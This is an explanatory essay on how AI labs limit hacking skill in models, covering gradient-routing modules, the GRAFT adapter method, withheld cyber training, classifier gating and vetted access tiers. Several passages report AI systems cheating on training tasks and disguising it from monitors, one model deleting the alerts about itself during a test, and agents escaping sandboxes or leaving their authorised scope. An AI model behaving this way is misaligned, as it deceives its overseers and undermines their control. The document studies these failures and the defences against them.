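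The probability p sets how strict the separation is. When the core never learned from restricted stories, the ratio for removed topics was 0.69. When it always learned from them, the ratio rose to 0.89, but the model also improved on general stories, from 0.90 to 0.97. So even in children's stories, keeping a subject out of the core reduces general ability somewhat.

### What the cybersecurity module contained

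For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens of text for each. On average across these subjects, GRAM again removed knowledge roughly as well as filtering did, with little effect on performance on general text.

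The cybersecurity text came from research papers on security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. It included no exploit collections or recordings of an agent attacking a machine. To show what the module had learned, the team marked the words that the model predicted less well with the module off. Their example sentence for cybersecurity defines a success rate for attacks that make a "victim model" misclassify things. Such attacks fool machine-learning systems and have little to do with breaking into a computer.

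The team also labelled text by its source, so a web page about network attacks would have counted as general text. The core's 13.4 billion tokens of web text came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the same corpus that the RedSage team searched. If security text also makes up 0.6% of FineWeb-Edu, the core was trained on about 80 million tokens of it, twice as many as the module. The true share could be higher or lower, but the core almost certainly learned some security from the web.

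This may be one reason removal was only partial. In one test of a 200-million-parameter model, switching modules off left an average compute ratio of 0.69 on the removed subjects. Rathi and Radford, who screened their entire corpus for medicine, got a related measure down to 1/7,000. The gap is far too large to be explained by the slight difference in how the two measures are calculated.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the virology module on and removing the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size, and removal became more effective as the models grew. The team suspects that small models learn mostly general language from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge, so removal takes more away from them. The team ran each method only once at the two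 largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the team attributes to a setting it should have adjusted.

The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the fine-tuning was mild. It used about half a million tokens per subject, 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The amount also stayed the same as the models and their training data grew, so the attack was weaker relative to the larger models.

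For the question of hacking, the more serious limit is that every result measures how well the model predicts text. A model could get worse at predicting the next word of a security paper and remain just as good at finding the unchecked copy in a picture viewer. Nobody gave the GRAM models a hacking task, and at these sizes they would probably have failed one even with every module switched on.

### When half the labels are missing

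Labels are a weak point of all these methods, and labels for hacking would be the worst because people disagree about which texts count. Roland and colleagues tested this weakness by hiding the labels for half of the training text from a 400-million-parameter model.

Ordinary filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the model still learned the restricted subjects from it. Its compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85, where lower means better removal. GRAM used the unlabelled text to train the core and all the modules at once, and its ratio was 0.60 after the team deleted the modules. GRAM was clearly better at removing the restricted subjects but slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99).

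It is surprising that this works, since nothing kept the unlabelled text out of the core. Roland and colleagues suggest that once the labelled papers have made the cybersecurity module good at security text, similar unlabelled text mostly strengthens the module instead of teaching the core the same things. They call this absorption, but have not tested it directly.

I don't think the result solves the labelling problem for hacking. The team hid labels regardless of content, so the labelled half was representative of the whole. A real classifier would catch exploit tutorials and miss memory-debugging guides every time. The module would then specialise in tutorials and might absorb little from the guides, which look more like ordinary programming text.

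### Adding the knowledge back later

A developer can also leave the restricted text out of pretraining and later train a separate branch of the model on it. The public gets the original, and approved users get the branch. Roland and colleagues compared two ways to do this. One fine-tunes a full copy of the model for each subject, so the developer has to store and run several large models. The other keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which the developer can attach or remove much like a GRAM module.

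With complete labels, adapters did about as well as GRAM on the four realistic subjects. In a single run at 200 million parameters, the adapters removed more than GRAM (0.61 against 0.69) but kept less of the subjects meant to be kept (0.90 against 1.11). Attaching several adapters at once made the model worse at everything, while GRAM modules worked well together, so four modules give 16 possible versions of one model. The adapters also did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

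If hacking is the only restricted subject, branching looks more practical. The developer needs only two versions of the model, so it gains nothing from combining modules. Branching also requires no change to pretraining beyond the filter. The developer could then train the security branch on the demonstrations and RL environments withheld from the public model. But the public model would still depend on the filter, and attack knowledge is hard to separate from programming knowledge.

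### Does the separation survive reinforcement learning?

Post-training may undo the separation. If a developer deletes the cybersecurity module and then trains the model with RL on difficult coding tasks, the model might relearn part of what the module contained, because debugging requires some of the same reasoning. If the developer instead keeps the module on during RL, the core may come to rely on it, and removing it later could damage the model's ordinary coding ability. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how post-training affects either GRAM or adapters.

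Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later used gradient routing in RL for a different purpose. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* aims to stop models from learning to cheat when the monitor catches only some kinds of cheating. As the previous section described, a penalty can teach a model to disguise its cheating in that situation. Their method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update.

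GRAFT adds two adapters to a finished model and freezes the original weights. Attempts that the monitor flags can change only the "forget" adapter, while all other attempts change both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and keeps the "retain" adapter. Disguising a cheat earns no extra reward, so training does not encourage the model to hide what it does.

Ward and colleagues tried this on an arithmetic puzzle, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor recognised one of them. When that method was penalised, the model gave it up and used another in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the team deleted the forget adapter. When cheating was impossible, the model with the adapter deleted also solved about 16 percentage points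 more of the puzzles than it had before training.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate coding demonstrations, half of which contained cheating. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, while a model trained only on the honest demonstrations cheated on about 30%. They ran each method only once, so the exact figures could easily change.

GRAFT might help with the accidental rewards for break-ins described in the last section. If a monitor caught some of the model's attempts to escape a sandbox, the developer could send the training updates from those attempts to the forget adapter and delete it before release. That would remove a habit of breaking out, but probably not the skill. The frozen network keeps everything it learned about security in pretraining, and the retain adapter keeps whatever the model learned from honest coding tasks, which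 no monitor would flag. In some of Ward and colleagues' simpler tests, deleting the forget adapter also removed part of what the model had learned about its actual task.

A convincing test for hacking would be to train a capable model with a cybersecurity module, delete the module, give the model the usual RL on coding, and then ask it to exploit unfamiliar software. If it did much worse at this than a version that had kept the module, but nearly as well at ordinary programming, hacking and programming would be more separable than they look.

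Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

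## What have the labs withheld, and how do they decide?

Anthropic says that in 2026 it gave its widely sold Opus models, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, no deliberate cyber training, a simpler approach than filtering or removable modules. Meanwhile, it offered a stronger line, Mythos, to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI instead trained a model to find vulnerabilities and then put safeguards around it. Both companies publish thresholds for dangerous cyber skill, but these mainly determine safeguards rather than what to leave out of training. Readers have to use release documents to piece together why a developer withheld training, and some of this is guesswork.

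### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to lower the skill

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Because of the model's cyber skill, Anthropic limited access to partners who would use it for defence. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, did not require this limit.

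Anthropic made its next model, Opus 4.7, generally available. In a blog post quoted by techyes, Anthropic said it would keep Mythos Preview's release limited and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. Opus 4.7 was the first of these. Anthropic added that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities.

"Differentially" presumably means that Anthropic wanted to lower cyber skill more than other skills. It did not disclose the method, but it could have filtered the text, used unlearning, or dropped security tasks from RL. The method was not GRAM, which Anthropic says no production Claude model has used. The cautious wording also leaves open whether the reduction worked, since a company can experiment with one, find that it doesn't work, and release the model anyway.

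The published scores don't show whether Anthropic's experiments in reducing Opus 4.7's cyber skills worked. In tests that Anthropic reported with Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 1.2% of trials, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, where the model only has to trigger a known flaw, the gap was much smaller, at 73.1% to 83.1%. A targeted reduction could produce this pattern by cutting exploitation and leaving bug-finding mostly intact, but weaker models may also fail at the harder task first. The older and cheaper Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern, with no working exploits and 65.2% on CyberGym, though Anthropic mentioned reducing skill only for Opus 4.7. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiments.

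### Leaving the training out of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May, wrote working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of trials, seven times Opus 4.7's rate. General improvement could explain the rise, but so could Anthropic dropping whatever it had tried on Opus 4.7. On OSS-Fuzz, though, Opus 4.7 did slightly better. On three targets, Opus 4.7 gained strong control over memory, which is one step short of hijacking the program. Opus 4.8 didn't reach that level on any target.

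The evidence that Opus 4.8 had no deliberate cyber training dates from July, when Anthropic released Opus 5 and, as Quartz reported, took the same approach with it. The executive summary of the Opus 4.8 card discusses the model's cyber scores but not the decision to leave out such training. So the public learned of that decision roughly two months after Opus 4.8's release, which matters for the question of government pressure below.

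Accounts of the Opus 5 decision also differ in scope. Anthropic writes in the card that it did not deliberately train the model on "cybersecurity tasks", a phrase that would include defensive work. SecurityWeek reports that the company avoided training it directly on *offensive* cyber tasks. If SecurityWeek's narrower description is right, Anthropic could still have rewarded Opus 5 for finding and fixing a buffer overflow in a proposed code change.

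That would be sensible to train. Anthropic tests secure and defensive coding separately in the same card, and it lets every Opus 5 user search source code for flaws so that coding customers can write safer programs. But a model that learns to find and fix memory errors also learns most of the analysis needed for an attack. If Anthropic excluded only offensive training, it withheld less than "no cyber training" suggests.

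| Model | Release in 2026 | Anthropic's account of the cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Not explicitly trained in cyber skills |
| Opus 4.7 | April or May | Experiments to reduce cyber skill |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | No deliberate cyber training (reported in July) |
| Sonnet 5 | June or July | Any skill likely comes from general ability, not targeted training |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks |
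| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No statement in the introduction to the cyber chapter |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No statement in the summary of results |

By Anthropic's own account, then, neither the models that are weak at hacking nor the strong one was deliberately trained to hack. The experiments on Opus 4.7 are the only step in the table that goes beyond leaving something out of training.

### The policy after Opus 5

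Until Opus 5.5, Anthropic's widely sold models were weaker at hacking than its restricted ones. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage operations, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use, scores 61.7%. The restricted models have since regained the lead with Mythos 5.2, which scores 76.3%.

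The page doesn't describe cyber training for any of these models, so it is still unclear whether Anthropic kept the policy for Opus 5.5. Either way, the company now relies on safeguards to stop most Opus customers from using a skill the model has.

Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, is still poor at hacking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it reached code execution in 4 of 410 runs on the Chrome flaws, and that a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the multi-stage challenges. Anthropic again matched the safeguards to the measured skill, giving Haiku 5.5 stricter cyber safeguards than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, and lighter ones than Sonnet 5.5.

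### OpenAI trained the skill and guarded it

OpenAI saw the same rise in ability earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In December, OpenAI warned that coming models might reach "High" on its Preparedness Framework, which sorts its models by dangerous capability. A model at that level could help with complex intrusions or develop exploits for unknown flaws.

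OpenAI said it was preparing access controls, monitoring, systems to detect and block misuse, and testing by outside specialists. It also planned to use refusal training to steer its models away from harmful requests while keeping them useful for education and defence. None of these safeguards was meant to make the models worse at hacking. OpenAI said its goal was to strengthen security teams, which it described as outnumbered and short of resources.

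In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to receive the High designation for cybersecurity, as *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* recounts. OpenAI announced at the launch that it was also the first model the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI evidently did not treat the High designation as a reason to leave such training out.

In an OpenAI cyber range test, GPT-5.3-Codex had to evade software that watches for intruders. After the test system told it that it had triggered an alert, the model found a password that the testers had left in the system logs by mistake. It used the password to get into the logging system, deleted the alerts about itself and completed the mission. In training, a grader that checked only the final result would have given this attempt the full reward.

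Under the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Critical is therefore the level that could plausibly affect training. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased, and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

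The rating thus slowed the work on Astra and changed the conditions for that work, which is different from deciding that the model should not learn to exploit software. A developer can meet the requirement for safeguards during development by improving containment and then running the same security tasks.

### Other developers

Xiaomi's approach is the clearest opposite of Anthropic's. It deliberately trained MiMo-V2.6 on security tasks and released the weights publicly. Beam's developer instead filtered attack material out of the training data.

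Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber alongside the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, and OpenAI has a GPT-6 Cyber, which is listed in the benchmark table on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 page. You can't tell from a product's name how the developer made the cyber version. A developer can train the model further on security tasks, in which case the ordinary version missed that training, or it can keep the same weights and remove some of the blocks, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable.

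Meta wrote a stronger rule than either Anthropic's tiers or OpenAI's levels. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* lists catastrophic scenarios, including the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. If a model would uniquely enable one of them and Meta could not reduce the risk enough, the company is supposed to stop developing it. That would withhold everything, including coding, so the rule does not help with the narrower choice between a coding task and a hacking task.

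### What Anthropic's thresholds require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. Its cyber tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic summarises the tiers in the Mythos 5.1 card:

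- In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with active cyber operations that use known techniques, but still needs human input to complete large ones.
- In Tier 2, a model conducts operations entirely by itself, develops novel offensive capabilities, and adapts in order to keep its foothold.

The tiers help determine which mitigations Anthropic must develop before a broad release. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2. It still chose additional safeguards for the public version because the model's test results were strong.

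The tiers are a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to withhold cyber training from Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is much better at exploitation and is still in Tier 1, so Opus 5 would have had to become considerably more capable before it might have reached Tier 2.

The boundary of Tier 2 is also open to interpretation. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes a later report in which an unreleased Claude model found and combined flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and the Linux kernel. On a Mac, the Chrome chain let a web page escape the browser's sandbox and start the Calculator app, a harmless way to prove control. Google assigned 62 CVE numbers to the Chrome findings, including 13 for sandbox escapes.

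Those flaws were new, but Tier 2 depends on whether the capability is new. A strict reading could exclude this case, because corrupting memory and then escaping a sandbox is a familiar kind of attack even when the bugs are fresh. A looser reading would include it, since an attacker with a working chain against an up-to-date browser has a novel offensive capability by any practical standard. Anthropic would have to explain its reading before outsiders could predict when Tier 2 applies. The report also shows that Anthropic still builds models with this skill, though it keeps some of them in-house.

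A developer also has to choose its RL environments before it knows how well the finished model will hack. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, so in principle it could remove security tasks when a snapshot scores too high. But it instead describes using the results in its final risk assessment, which looks at the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

### Which cyber data would a developer leave out?

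Anthropic's cards categorize cyber work in the most detail when they describe its classifiers. The Opus 4.8 card divides this work into three groups. "Prohibited use" covers activities that almost always serve a harmful purpose, such as writing computer worms. "High risk dual use" covers work that has some innocent uses but could cause significant harm, such as developing exploits. "Dual use" covers work that is commonly innocent, such as detecting vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocked the first two groups by default and allowed the third.

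A developer could apply the same three groups to training data, leaving out worms and exploit development but keeping vulnerability detection. Opus 5's results look roughly like what this would produce, since it nearly matched Mythos 5 at causing crashes but lagged at turning them into attacks. However, Anthropic has not said that it sorts training tasks this way, and a model trained on no security tasks could show the same pattern if exploitation is just harder than causing crashes.

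The groups would also need some adjustment for training. A classifier sorts requests partly by what the user is trying to achieve, but training has no user with good or bad intentions. A task to write an exploit teaches the model the same thing whether the designer imagined a penetration tester or a thief. The groups would instead need to reflect how much each task improves attack skill and how much it improves the skills the developer wants. Some exploit tasks might then be worth keeping because they teach careful debugging, while some apparently harmless tasks might not be worth keeping.

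### The pauses of August and September

Both companies did withhold reinforcement in the late summer of 2026, though mainly because they could not contain their models safely.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber evaluations with faulty settings. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that the disclosures made it less certain.

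OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended deployment-focused RL on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and started it on 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

In a second, broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in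 internal tests, according to Reuters.

These pauses count as withholding while they continue, but they probably have little lasting effect on hacking skill. If a developer plans 10,000 training steps, stops for two weeks after step 6,000 and then runs the other 4,000 on the same tasks, the model ends up with about the same skill, two weeks later than planned. The result changes only if the developer removes or repairs some of the tasks during the break. Repairs could matter a good deal, since a model can't earn rewards for breaking out of a sandbox that has no holes.

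The companies also chose what to pause based on how dangerous the training was to run. An ordinary coding task with an internet connection may be riskier to run than an exploit task on an isolated machine. OpenAI's September pause covered all training that involved tools, including office work and programming, which suggests that the company was not trying to limit hacking skill alone.

### Why Anthropic left the training out

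Anthropic states the decision about Opus 5 in one sentence at the start of the cyber chapter and gives no reason there. The best-documented motive is in the blog post about Opus 4.7. Anthropic wanted to try its new safeguards on a model that would do less damage if they failed, so it tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at hacking. It is natural to infer that the same motive applied to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because both came out while Anthropic was still revising its classifiers.

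Anthropic also documents that cyber skill determines how heavily it restricts a model. It gave Sonnet 5 the same kind of safeguards as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because, as Anthropic explains, Sonnet 5 was far less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. Opus 5 got safeguards close to those of Fable 5 because it came near Mythos 5 in some tests. The reasoning resembles a simple estimate of harm:

$$\text{expected successful attacks} \approx n \times j \times s$$

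Here n is the number of attempted attacks, j is the share that get past the safeguards, and s is the chance that the model then succeeds. In the Firefox test, s was 0.088 for Opus 4.8, 0.524 for Opus 5 and 0.884 for Mythos 5. With equal numbers of attempts, the safeguards on Opus 4.8 could let through ten times as many attacks as those on Mythos 5's weights for the same number of successes. The safeguards on Opus 5 could let through only 1.7 times as many. One browser test can't represent all attacks, and Anthropic doesn't publish a calculation like this, but the numbers help explain why it gave Opus 4.8 fairly loose blocks and Opus 5 much tighter ones.

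Looser blocks are valuable to a company that sells coding tools because each false alarm interrupts a customer doing ordinary work. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic presents the model as one for everyday use and makes it the default on one of its subscriptions. thezvi writes that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's.

Part of that improvement came from letting Opus 5 users search source code for flaws, which is unrelated to how Anthropic trained the model. Comparing Opus 5 with the later Fable 5.1 is cleaner because both allow these searches. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and that it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber skill. Greater skill therefore makes a model somewhat less convenient for ordinary customers, which gives Anthropic an incentive to withhold cyber training.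 Its own documents support the existence of that incentive, but it is an inference that Anthropic acted on it.

Anthropic also uses Opus 4.8 to answer flagged cyber requests sent to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on most interfaces, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. This use requires a model that is good at programming but bad at attacks. Anthropic may not have planned it when training Opus 4.8, but it is a reason to value such a model.

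Demand for coding skill limits how much developers can reduce hacking skill, because better coding brings some hacking skill with it. A developer could reduce hacking skill further by training less on long programming tasks, but it would be giving up its main product. It gives up much less by leaving out explicit security tasks. Anthropic gave up even less because customers who needed exploit development could apply for Mythos.

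Anthropic most likely saw what Mythos Preview could do, doubted that its new classifiers were ready for such a model on general sale, and decided not to add to the Opus line's cyber skill while it improved the classifiers. The doubts about the safeguards and the link between skill and restrictions are documented. Whether Anthropic weighed losing cyber customers against pleasing coding customers is not documented, and its private reasoning may have been quite different.

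### Did the US government force the decision?

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model for a time. Opus 5 followed in July with its statement about cyber training. In listing the possible benefits of this approach, thezvi writes that it gives defenders more access to a relatively superior tool and lets Anthropic "hope the government is calmer", but he doesn't claim that officials asked for it. He also suspects that trouble with the White House kept Anthropic from giving Fable its improved classifiers, which would be government influence on safeguards, not on training data.

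The dates count against the stronger claim. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 before the controls, so it must have chosen that model's training tasks earlier still. Its statement about Opus 4.8 may be less reliable because it only surfaced in July, when the company had reason to present its past choices as cautious. The remark about Opus 4.7 avoids this problem because Anthropic published it at that model's release, before Opus 4.8 came out in May. That remark also describes a more active attempt to hold back cyber skill than anything the company has reported since. Officials might have applied pressure privately in the spring, but that would need separate evidence.

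The controls could still have influenced Opus 5. Its knowledge runs to May 2026 and it was released on 24 July, so Anthropic probably did much of the post-training in June and July. Anthropic could have added security tasks then, but the treatment of Mythos 5 gave it a good reason not to. The government may therefore have helped sustain a policy that Anthropic had already adopted, though the policy might have continued anyway.

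Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September with stronger cyber skills than Mythos 5.1 on several tests, which makes it hard to believe that officials were insisting on weak cyber skills in widely sold models. The government was still involved at that point. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic works with the US government to review applicants for its least restricted level of access. The officials' documented role is in deciding who may use these skills, not whether Anthropic trains them.

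## How is access limited once a model has the skill?

Anthropic left cyber training out of Opus 5, but the model still wrote working exploits in more than half of the Firefox trials. The company therefore also relies on capability gating, in which the model keeps the skill and the developer controls who can use it. OpenAI gates models that it deliberately trained on security work.

### How Anthropic screens requests

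As a language model reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which vary with the subject and with what the model is about to write. Anthropic runs a probe on the activations of all Opus 5 traffic. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds very little cost.

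If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. Anthropic trained these classifiers on conversations that break its rules and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, because these can enable widespread abuse.

Some invented numbers show why two stages help. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. The probe flags 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. The second model then blocks 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 5% of the innocent ones:

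$$\text{harmful blocked} = 1{,}000 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 903$$

$$\text{innocent blocked} = 999{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 999$$

Only about 2% of the traffic reaches the expensive second model. Harmful requests are so rare that just over half of the blocked conversations are innocent, even though the system blocks only one innocent conversation in a thousand. Improving the second model would not catch the 50 harmful conversations that the probe misses, because they never reach it.

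Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. It calls this the safety margin, and it chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### What the classifiers block

After the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic published a more detailed version of the groups it had used for Opus 4.8:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
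|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

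Prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, though Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them. A high-risk activity can be legitimate or criminal, depending on who does it and with whose permission. A classifier can't verify either from the conversation alone, so Anthropic blocks high-risk activities unless it has vetted the user.

Opus 5 has almost the same blocks, the main exception being that anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code. Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws remain blocked. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

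### Does the source-code line make sense?

Anthropic allows these searches because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This reasoning holds up well for a company's private software. Outsiders can't paste in code they don't have, so the searches mostly help the owner.

It works much less well for open-source software, because anyone can download the code for Firefox or the Linux kernel. The exception therefore lets strangers search for flaws in some of the world's most widely used programs. Opus 5 crashed most of the targets in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, all of which were open source.

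Anthropic defends flaw-finding by citing the security community's long-standing view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But this argument depends on disclosure, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that an attacker keeps secret. The block on exploit writing is more relevant to such an attacker, who must then write the exploit himself or find another model to do it. That is a serious obstacle if the flaw is a difficult one in a browser, but a small one if the flaw is easy to exploit.

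The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Fable 5 rule against finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic described Opus 5 as almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities. Letting Opus 5 search any source code would be consistent with that rule only if other public models had largely caught up by July, or if Anthropic had decided that the benefit to programmers was worth the risk.

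Access limits hinder defenders who have only the compiled program. Malware usually reaches an analyst in compiled form, and Anthropic lists reverse-engineering it as benign. The classifiers must therefore distinguish reverse-engineering malware from searching an ordinary program for flaws, though the two can involve much of the same work.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers mostly block and allow what Anthropic intended. Opus 5 blocked far fewer defensive searches than Fable 5, while its block rate for compiled programs fell only slightly. However, the test conversations came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked out, so the results provide little evidence about conversations that the probes miss.

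In October, Help Net Security quoted Anthropic as saying that its public models could look for vulnerabilities in "owned source code". The word "owned" would exclude a stranger searching Firefox's code for them. This is reasonable if Anthropic means it as a rule for users, but it would be very hard to enforce with classifiers, because a file doesn't show who is reading it or why.

The line also covers only the search for new flaws. An intruder can instead exploit outdated software or reused passwords, as on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The block on penetration testing matters more against such attacks.

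### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of gating because they have the same weights. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they also cost the same, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, so the public version is only about as good as that model at cyber tasks. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

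CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that, without its safeguards, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in a set of open-source programs, compared with 1% with them.

These safeguards also block harmless requests from the public. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in its general index to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A refusal rate that high will include many harmless questions, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

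Anthropic forecast at launch that Opus 5 would have 85% fewer interventions than Fable 5, but each user's experience depends on how much of their work relates to security.

In June, when it expanded access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills. It then released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The statement and the release can be reconciled if Anthropic considered the new classifiers strong but imprecise. Sending nearly every security question to a weaker model protects against misuse, but it also keeps legitimate defenders from using the stronger one.

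The US government was not satisfied for long. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, in the newsletter mtslive, recounts that Amazon's security team reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that this report led to the export ban in June. Anthropic later tested other models and found that every one it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration in the report.

That is a good reason to judge a safeguard failure by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. This one apparently added very little. A failure that exposed Mythos 5's ability to exploit browsers would be much more serious. mtslive argues that such a long operation would also be harder to hide from a classifier than a single question. This is plausible because the classifier would have many chances to detect it.

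### Who can get the fuller version of Claude

Anthropic began with two separate schemes. In April, it offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that secure critical software. That scheme had grown by June, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The other scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, started with Opus 4.7 and gave vetted professionals looser safeguards on Anthropic's ordinary models.

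On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes, as it announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every approved user can now get a Mythos model, and the blocks depend on the user's tier. These are the rules in early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
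| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm needs evidence of its work, such as a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw, or a recognised accreditation. Smaller firms can instead show that they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and have done recent work.

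These checks establish who the users are and whether they do security work, but not whether every later job is legitimate. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but Anthropic relies largely on the teams' word. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse afterwards. Some requests are off limits in every tier, including those that involve extortion, mass destruction of data or a stated malicious purpose.

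A criminal could also steal an approved user's login, so the program has rules for account security. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing. It also no longer allows long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, because a thief could use a stolen key for months.

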